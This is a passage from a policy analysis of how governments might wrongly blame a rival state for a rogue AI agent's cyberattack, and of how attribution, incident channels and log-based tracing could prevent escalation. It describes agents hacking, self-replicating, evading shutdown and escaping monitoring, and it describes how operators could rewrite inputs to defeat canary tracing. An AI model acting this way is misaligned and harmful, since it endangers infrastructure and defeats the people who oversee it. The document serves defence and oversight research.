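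The players always knew who their enemy was and learned from the briefing which country could hack them. The games therefore tested how people react to a known threat from a known rival. A real government that discovered an unexplained intrusion would have to guess what the threat was and who was behind it.

### Catalytic war

Strategists in the early Cold War worried that a third party might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, called this "catalytic war" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A smaller power might, for instance, secretly explode a nuclear weapon in an American city and wait for Washington to retaliate against Moscow. Few countries could have done this then, because it required a nuclear weapon, a way to deliver it unnoticed, and some confidence that the superpowers would not talk to each other first.

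James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear weapons, argued in a 2021 article that new technology has made the idea more plausible. A third party no longer needs a bomb, because it could fake a video of a leader giving orders or corrupt the data that a warning system relies on. Even a non-state group might attempt this.

Kahn's third party wanted a war, but a rogue AI could cause one while pursuing another goal, like the agent in the substation example that was only looking for computing capacity. Such an AI would probably be less likely to start a war than a deliberate plotter, who could choose the most dangerous moment and plant evidence to suit it. But an agent that didn't know it was causing a crisis would have no reason to stop, while a plotter would have one if exposure looked likely.

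No third party is known to have started a war between major powers (a "catalytic war") through a cyberattack. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because few third parties have had both the means and a reason to try. Two governments on the edge of war may also each have good reasons to doubt the apparent source of an attack that would make no sense for the other side to launch. A catalytic war would start only if both governments overlooked those reasons or decided that waiting was too dangerous.

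### Whether restraint would hold during a war

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from peacetime and from attackers who were being careful. States often choose cyber operations because they want to avoid a war, so they limit the damage and can stop if the response is too strong. Some of the restraint seen in past incidents was therefore the attackers' own, and a rogue AI would show similar restraint only by accident.

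Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the risk of escalation from cyber operations depends on relations between the countries involved and can change quickly. In relative peace, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a less threatening alternative to bombs. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, for example, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. But once war seems likely, each side has more reason to use its cyber capabilities before the other does. Healey and Jervis call this reversal the escalation inversion.

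However, states have sometimes shown restraint even during wars. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Germany and its allies publicly blamed Russia in May, but did not treat the damage as a reason to enter the war. They had strong reasons to stay out, the turbines kept running, and the hackers' real target was obviously Ukraine.

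The consequences would depend largely on which state was blamed. If a rogue AI attacked a country at war and that country's government blamed its existing enemy, the mistake might only add a few targets to a long list, as in Gaza. It could still be serious if leaders responded by attacking something they had so far spared, such as the enemy's power stations or nuclear command network. Blaming a country that had stayed out of the war would be more dangerous, because retaliation could draw that country in.

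A single AI attack that did limited damage would probably lead to an accusation, expulsions, sanctions or a secret cyberattack in return. A campaign that lasted for weeks and killed people would be unlike nearly everything in the incident data. Each new attack would increase the benefit of stopping the supposed culprit, and so increase the pressure to act on weaker evidence. Past restraint is therefore a poor guide to how states would respond, and there are too few cases to estimate the risk reliably.

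A long campaign would also give investigators more evidence, such as attacks on targets the rival had no reason to hit. The agent might even keep attacking during a ceasefire that both armies respected. A government that had not retaliated in the first week would be much better placed to notice these signs.

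## What a wrong diagnosis does to the response

A government that blames its rival for a rogue AI's attack may avoid a war by not retaliating, but the AI will still be running. Some of the usual measures against a foreign intelligence service also work against an AI agent. Officials would take other useful steps late, and a few of the usual measures would make the agent harder to stop.

### Two responses to one blackout

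In the substation case, both responses begin at the power company, with steps that don't depend on who the intruder is. Engineers restore the two substations, cancel the contractor's password and search the network for other ways the intruder could get back in.

If the government thinks a rival state is responsible, it tries to change the behaviour of that state's leader. Intelligence agencies classify the evidence so that the rival can't learn how they detected the intrusion. Ministers consider a public accusation, expulsions, sanctions, a higher military alert or a retaliatory strike.

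If the government suspects a rogue AI, it tries to reach the computers the AI runs on. Officials ask AI companies and cloud providers to search their records for the stolen password, the rented server and the times of the commands. The software firm finds a match, stops its agent, closes the agent's accounts and tells the owners of any other stolen passwords to change them. The firm and the model's developer keep the logs and an isolated copy of the model for investigators, and check whether the agent has copied itself elsewhere. Officials can also use the logs to identify and warn other organisations the agent entered, including those in other countries.

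| Step | Value against a state | Value against a rogue AI | If officials wrongly blame a state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel stolen passwords, repair systems | High | High | No change |
| Warn other utilities | High | High | The warning may describe the wrong intruder |
| Ask AI companies to search their logs | Low | High | Late |
| End the agent's run | None | High | Late |
| Keep the logs and a copy of the model | Low | High | Late, perhaps after someone has deleted them |
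| Classify the evidence | High | Harmful | The operator never sees the clues |
| Expel diplomats, impose sanctions | Some | None | The rival is less likely to help |
| Strike back | Some | None | A second conflict begins and evidence may disappear |

Secrecy could do a lot of damage unnoticed, because an intelligence agency would probably classify the password, server address and times that an operator needs to recognise its own agent. The rival's government is also unusually well placed to help, because the rented server is on its territory. Its police could seize the server and find out who paid for it, and they might discover that the agent had entered networks in their own country too.

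Some rivals may be better prepared for a request to help with a rogue AI agent than their adversaries assume. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But a government that believes the rival is guilty won't ask for help. If it retaliates by hacking the server the agent used, it may also wipe one of the best records of what the agent did.

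Officials have a good reason to keep their evidence secret. If the rival is guilty, sharing the evidence shows its hackers which of their methods failed. But a list of a few stolen passwords and connection times gives away much less than a full forensic report, so officials could ask an AI company a narrow question without revealing the rest of their case.

### RAND's "robot insurgency"

The RAND exercise tested how senior people weigh these options before they know who attacked. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including some former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only one of the four groups was made up entirely of officials.

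In the first half of each two-hour session, players did not know who had caused the deaths in Los Angeles and similar attacks around the world. Their options included taking military action against states that might be involved and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. By the second half, the agents responsible had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives, and the agents did not communicate.

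While the attacker was unknown, players in every session debated the most likely culprit. They thought an attack by terrorists would call for a broad coalition that included China. They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Players said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action.

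Once they knew about the AI, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and wished a back channel to Beijing already existed. They wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

Smith and colleagues reported the main themes of the discussions but gave no count of final recommendations, so it is unclear how many players would have struck China in the first week. The scenario also mentioned AI agents from the start and revealed the true cause after a week, so no group had to think of a rogue AI unprompted or act for long on a wrong diagnosis.

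Players saw a conflict between mobilising against China and working closely with it. Many useful steps against a rogue AI don't involve that conflict. Asking American AI companies to search their logs, for example, would not stop the navy from preparing for a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

The United States and China have since moved closer to setting up the back channel. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American and Chinese officials had discussed warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). US officials announced plans for an incident line, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement.

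### What a delay costs

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by how severe they are and how long they persist. Persistence largely determines how much harm a few weeks of blaming the wrong culprit would do.

The harm from a wrong diagnosis is fairly predictable if the agent runs on its operator's machines and stops when the operator ends the run. If such an agent breaks into two organisations a day and investigators spend three weeks pursuing a foreign government, there will be 42 more break-ins before the attacks end. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts incidents that a developer can stop without outside help in the mildest of three classes.

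Some operators can now act quickly, but only once they notice a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It also describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. An operator may therefore depend on a tip from a victim, and a government looking for foreign hackers has no reason to send one.

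Delay is much more dangerous if the agent can survive without its operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents copying themselves, securing computing power and evading shutdown, so that they keep running after their assigned task ends. This requires a model the agent can keep using, machines powerful enough to run it, and money or stolen accounts to keep those machines going. A provider can cut off an agent that relies on a commercial model by closing its account, but not one that has its own copy of an open-weight model.

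*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI agents in tests could break into vulnerable machines and install working copies of a model, which could then do the same elsewhere. Keeping these copies running for weeks while defenders hunt for them would be harder.

If an agent could do that, the harm from delay would grow quickly. Suppose it starts with ten copies and the number doubles every three days. There would be about 50 copies after one week, 250 after two and 1,280 after three. The number would grow by about 1,000 in the third week of a mistaken investigation, compared with about 40 in the first.

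Growth might also depend on how many agents there are at the start. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that hack into computers and use them to run more agents. If the agents collaborate, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so the population can grow unchecked once it exceeds a critical number. In the model, adding agents can push the population past that number even if no agent becomes more capable. An operator that hadn't heard about the attack could accidentally do this by starting more agents.

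Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable AI has escaped its operator but still depends on computers that people can identify. A wrong diagnosis would do the most harm during this window. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

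Researchers disagree about what could still be done if a wrong diagnosis delayed the response. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), shutting down servers would no longer work once an AI could replicate reliably. Gruetzemacher thinks people could still regain control in many cases, though with enormous sacrifices, because an AI needs data centres, networks and electricity. A delay of a few days would also matter less if people lost control gradually, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes as most likely.

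### Containing an AI that has already spread

A government that discovered its mistake late would have few good options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three options that the United States might conceivably use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity.

One possible response to a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to produce strong pulses over a tenth of the Earth's land, and the walls of data centres might still protect the computers inside. Without prior communication, the operation would look exactly like a nuclear first strike. A government that had spent the previous month accusing its rival of an attack would find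 it especially hard to convince that rival that the target was an AI.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers behind the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. Even if all 13 servers went offline, stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

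The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that countries need to coordinate before a crisis. Two governments that had just exchanged sanctions or air strikes would find that coordination harder to arrange.

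A wrong diagnosis could also lead officials to relax too early. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. If officials lift restrictions after containment alone, the AI may start operating again. For example, it might have left copies of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing. A government that blamed its rival might reconnect its networks after the two sides signed a ceasefire, without knowing whether the AI was gone.

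### Whether defenders need the right name

A security engineer could reasonably object that misidentifying the attacker does little harm, because changing a password locks out a spy, a thief or an AI agent alike. Hugging Face had cancelled its stolen credentials before it learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The RAND players' no-regret measures apply the same principle to a whole country. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor.

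For a single victim, the objection is largely right. If the agent has no other way into the power company and no copies elsewhere, the engineers can remove it even if they believe it is a foreign spy. The mistake might then lead to little more than an awkward diplomatic protest.

Removing a rogue agent from one network doesn't stop it from trying the next. Human hackers also move on to other victims, and a government often can't do much about that. But a rogue agent's operator might be willing to end the attacks within an hour of a phone call. If so, the damage the agent does while investigators wrongly blame a rival state is avoidable.

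The suspected culprit also affects where defenders look. If they expect a particular hacking group, they may search for its usual malware and overlook a small program that an agent wrote for this one job. They may also stop searching once they find everything that group normally leaves behind. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards essential, but think they may be insufficient against an AI outside human control.

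A wrong diagnosis matters most outside the victim's network. Engineers can remove an intruder without knowing who or what it is, but a government has to decide which country is responsible before it can impose sanctions, expel diplomats or launch a strike. Those actions could do more harm than the original intrusion, and repairing the damaged systems would not reverse them.

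## Shared, independent and joint attribution

When a government blames another country, it usually relies on its own intelligence agencies, which the accused state has little reason to trust. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed letting a third party investigate, or letting rivals compare their evidence. Most of these proposals were made before anyone had to consider a rogue AI. If a rogue AI were responsible, much of the best evidence would belong to a company.

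### Investigators who work for no government

In February 2017, Microsoft called for an independent organisation that would investigate cyberattacks by states and publish the evidence. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That June, RAND published a more detailed plan in *Stateless Attribution*, a study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues that Microsoft funded. The study proposed a consortium of technical, legal and policy experts, which would take a case when the victim asked, work mainly from the victim's records, and publish its findings for others to criticise.

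Governments could not join RAND's proposed consortium. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that reviewed the plan, explains that RAND wanted members from across geopolitical divides to reduce the risk of political influence on the findings. Those findings were meant for people who distrust governments. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* describes public suspicion of official statements, even those from democracies. A neutral country that would dismiss a report from the NSA might believe a panel with Chinese and American members.

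Critics object that such a body would have no secret intelligence. In the Olympic Destroyer case, outside researchers proved that somebody had forged the clues but could not establish who. The objection is weaker for a rogue AI, because there are no orders for a spy agency to intercept and an AI company's logs may be enough to attribute the activity. But unlike IAEA inspectors, the consortium would have no treaty right of access and would need the company's consent to see its logs.

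Funding is also difficult because the most likely donors are large technology companies, one of which might own a stake in the operator. Microsoft, for example, is a major investor in OpenAI, so a panel that depended on Microsoft's money would have had a conflict of interest over the Hugging Face attack.

Nobody has yet set up the consortium that RAND proposed, and governments can ignore even a respected body's findings. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

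### Making accusers show their evidence

Eichensehr (2020), an American law professor, would let governments keep investigating, but she argues that international law should require them to support any public accusation against a state with enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate it. Security companies, academics and other governments could then test the claim. She criticises the United States, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom for blocking the development of such standards. The Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* describes similar calls from security firms and scholars for agreed levels of transparency.

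Governments worry that publishing evidence will teach hackers how to avoid detection, but if a rogue AI was responsible, publication could also lead its operator to come forward. Eichensehr's rule would cover only public accusations, so a government that retaliated in secret would not have to explain itself.

Eichensehr explains in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that under international law, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for a wrongful act. Countermeasures are responses that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling another government's servers. A government that targeted the wrong country would therefore be breaking the law, even if it had acted in good faith.

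A state facing grave and imminent danger can sometimes plead necessity instead, which doesn't require it to blame anyone. In the substation case, the government might use that argument to justify disabling the rented server without accusing the rival, though the rival might still see this as an attack.

### When allies investigate together

Allied governments already coordinate their accusations. On the same day in July 2021, the United States, Britain and the European Union condemned the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The American and British governments blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, while the EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. China rejected the accusation.

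Joint attribution statements mostly rest on secret intelligence, and a few agencies may have supplied all of it. If ten governments sign after reading the same American report, they add political support but no evidence. Suppose two agencies with separate sources each find evidence that is ten times as likely if the rival is guilty as if it is innocent. Together, their findings are 100 times as likely if the rival is guilty. If the second agency only read the first one's report, the figure is still ten.

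Allies can also slow a government down. Brake points out in *Cyberspace’s Other Attribution Problem* that the victim of a major cyberattack would have to convince its allies of the attack's scale and effects. A sceptical ally could ask during those discussions whether anyone had checked for a rogue AI.

A finding by a state's allies rarely convinces the state it accuses. In March 2010, the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank, killing 46 sailors. A team that included experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. North Korea denied this and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea did not accept the offer on those terms. The UN Security Council condemned the attack that July without naming an attacker.

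### The Dogger Bank commission

A century earlier, Britain and Russia had both taken part in an inquiry into a mistaken attack. On the night of 21 October 1904, Russia's Baltic Fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its officers had heard rumours of Japanese torpedo boats in European waters, and near the Dogger Bank they mistook British trawlers for the enemy. The fleet sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and hit some of its own ships.

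Britain, Japan's ally, prepared its navy for war. The Russian admiral, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, insisted that torpedo boats had been among the trawlers. But by 28 October the two governments had agreed to an international inquiry, and Russia left several officers behind as witnesses when the fleet sailed on.

The commission in Paris had one admiral each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. In February 1905 the admirals reported that no torpedo boats had been present, and most of them found that Rozhestvensky had not been justified in opening fire. They added that their findings did not discredit his military ability or his humanity. Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation.

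The inquiry took four months, which is far too slow for a modern crisis. But the governments agreed to it within a week, and that gave both of them a reason to wait. Leaders disputing the cause of a blackout could likewise agree to an inquiry before anyone knew what had happened.

The commission's job was easier than investigating a rogue AI would be, because everyone knew whose guns had fired. The admirals only had to decide whether the Russians had seen what they said they saw. Both governments also wanted to avoid a war with each other, and Russia was already struggling against Japan. An inquiry can help leaders like these avoid war, but it can't restrain leaders who want to fight.

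### The American–Chinese incident channel

Rivals can also talk directly. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the talks left out US chip export controls, a subject that could easily have derailed them. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI.

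According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described the plan as covering "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council referred to AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

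The channel is meant to let either government alert the other to a serious AI incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The article quotes no official on whether a government must report an incident that began at a private company. Neither government has publicly reported using the channel.

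At their next meeting, in Shenzhen that November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Human involvement would not prevent a mistaken accusation, since people decided to fight over Košice in 1941 and the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964.

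A near miss earlier in 2026 may have encouraged the two governments to talk. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) summarises a CNN report about the war on Iran. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

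CNN cited four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. Huxiu's only evidence that the incident led to the channel is the timing. American officials avoided the mistake because someone checked the evidence. A phone call to Beijing might not have helped much, because they would have expected China to deny the smuggling whether or not it had happened.

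Existing U.S.-China hotlines have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* explains that the two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. Officials who already knew each other might be more likely to answer a call.

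Even if the other side answered a call, it would hear only a claim. The channel would be much more useful if officials could also send details for the other side to check.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

An AI company needs a way to find the right run among millions. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes doing this with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that an agent will read and pass on to its model. The method works as follows:

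1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force, puts the canary where the agent will find it.
2. The investigator records when the agent reads it.
3. The investigator sends the canary and a narrow time window to companies that host AI models.
4. Each company searches its logs for that period and identifies the accounts whose sessions contained the canary.

The simplest canary is a random reference code. If the operator isn't trying to hide, a company can find the code with an ordinary text search. The researchers recovered every code they put into conversations and the servers used in hacking exercises, provided the code reached the model. Some web agents summarise pages before the model sees them, which can remove the code.

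The power company might not need to plant a canary, because any long text that the agent read can serve as one if it was unique at the time. For example, the company's server may have sent the agent a random session number and recorded it.

An operator who wants to hide can rewrite everything before it reaches the model. To counter this, the researchers planted a combination of five ordinary features in each session, such as a web page's purpose, layout and style, and counted a match when a detector found most of them. In the hardest version, the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any they found, but didn't know which five the investigator had chosen.

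| Where the agent was working | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious problem when one state accuses another. If 10,000 innocent sessions were running during the search window, an error rate of 3.6 per cent would produce 360 false matches alongside the real one. Investigators could reduce that number by requiring more features to match, but they would also miss more real matches. The error rate is also based on only 150 sessions. A company could use these results to decide where to look, but they are not strong enough to prove who attacked a power grid.

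A rogue AI is in some ways the easier case, because its operator usually has no reason to disguise what it reads, so a simple code should be enough. The method fails if the agent runs on its own copy of a model, since no outside company has logs to search. It also assumes that the company is honest and will accept the investigator's request, which may not be true if the company is in a hostile state.

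### Identifiers, logs and reporting laws

Agents could also identify themselves. Some AI products already add a cryptographic signature to their web requests, which a website can check against a key the company has published. A signature is much better evidence than an account name containing "OpenAI", because only someone with the secret key can produce it. But an agent that finds its own way onto the internet may bypass the software that signs its requests, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that the company's AI wasn't involved. Someone who stole the key could also frame the company.

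Records help investigators only if they are kept long enough. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. "High-risk" covers uses such as recruitment and the control of critical infrastructure, so an agent used to find cheap computing power might not be covered. Some AI providers also let business customers opt out of having their requests stored.

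Reporting laws could reveal incidents before anyone accuses a foreign state. The EU sets reporting deadlines for the most powerful models, and California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts under the Californian law only if it causes death or injury, which excludes most of what agents did in 2026. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline.

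Under these laws, incident reports go to the developer's own government, which may not be the victim's. California also exempts the reports from its public records law. A power company abroad would hear about an incident only if officials chose to pass on the warning. A channel between rival states would be most useful when officials need to pass on such a warning.

Malik and colleagues propose a separate rule for autonomous cyber weapons. A government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising a weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. Committee members could question the officials who had reviewed the weapon, since consistent false testimony is harder to produce than a false document. But at most one of the six democratic oversight bodies in the study could lawfully receive such a notice today.

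### Outside investigators at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into the Hugging Face attack is a useful model of outside investigation. The two groups agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published their findings four weeks later. METR took no payment for the work.

The three investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the first data had gaps, so the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message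 board activity. Because most transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The investigators had to answer seven questions, including what the agents had been told to do and whether they had hidden their actions. The terms excluded the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators said the text disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

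The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed mistakes but no lies, though they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The inquiry still found strong evidence on the question that matters most between states, which is whether anyone ordered the attack. The investigators saw the agents' original tasks and could follow the agents' reasoning from those tasks to the attack, which strongly suggests that no one at OpenAI ordered it.

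A hostile government would probably be less satisfied with this investigation, because all three investigators came from American organisations, OpenAI supplied the data, and nobody from the victim's side took part. In an international dispute, the team would need members chosen by the accuser and the right to search the company's systems itself.

### How an accused state could prove its innocence

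Suppose the software firm in the substation case is based in the rival state. The firm discovers that its agent caused the blackout, and the rival's government wants to prove that its own hackers were not involved. Several parties would have to disclose evidence:

| Who discloses | What they disclose | What it could show | Why the other side might doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accusing government | Stolen password, server address, times of commands | Which agent to look for | It may have left out evidence against its own theory |
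| Software firm | The agent's task, reasoning and commands | Nobody ordered the attack | The rival could have made the firm forge or trim its logs |
| Model provider | Its own copy of the agent's requests | The firm's logs are genuine | It may be under the same government's control |
| Server company | Who rented the server, and how they paid | The agent used the firm's account | Hackers could have used the firm as cover |
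| Rival's cyber command | Records of the operations it authorised | This attack was not among them | Only the rival holds the records, and it could leave one out |

The accuser has an incentive to withhold some details, because a rival that had all of them could write a false log to match. For example, if the accuser mentions the stolen password but not the files the intruder copied, it can check whether the firm's logs list the right files. But a correct list shows only that the logs came from the real intruder, and a guilty rival would have those records too.

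The start of the log, which should show an ordinary request for computing capacity, is therefore more important than its account of the break-in. The rival could invent such a start after the accusation, unless the firm had already sealed its logs. The firm could seal them by immediately sending a hash of each hour's records to organisations in several countries, so that anyone could later check that the records had not changed. Sealing can't prove that the records were true or complete, but a forger would have had to prepare the false story before the blackout.

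In the earlier crisis example, investigators put the probability of a rogue AI at about 0.4 per cent before they saw any logs. If a rogue AI would always leave logs like these, the investigators would think one more likely than not only if they believed that a guilty rival had less than about a 1 in 230 chance of producing equally convincing logs. If publicity about rogue AI had raised their prior from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a chance below about 1 in 23 would be enough. Two governments with different priors could therefore examine the same logs and disagree about whether a rogue AI left them or the rival forged them.

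The records of the rival's cyber command would be the hardest to obtain. To show that an operation isn't in them, the rival would have to reveal all its other operations, including those against the accuser. It could let a few neutral inspectors read the records in private, but they couldn't know whether the records were complete. The accuser would probably find it more convincing if its own spies reported that the blackout had surprised the rival's officers.

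The agent might also have broken into networks in the rival's country, leading each government to suspect the other. Neither would want to disclose its evidence first, in case the other adjusted its story to fit. They could exchange hashes of their evidence and then release the files at the same time, so that each could check that the other had not changed its files since the exchange. Matching passwords and server addresses in both sets of files would suggest that one intruder had attacked both countries, though a state can damage its own networks to look like a victim.

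Even if the accuser accepted that nobody had ordered the attack, it could still blame the rival for failing to control a company on its territory, much as McKinley blamed Spain over the *Maine*. The two states would then be arguing about compensation and regulation, which is much less dangerous than arguing about an act of war.
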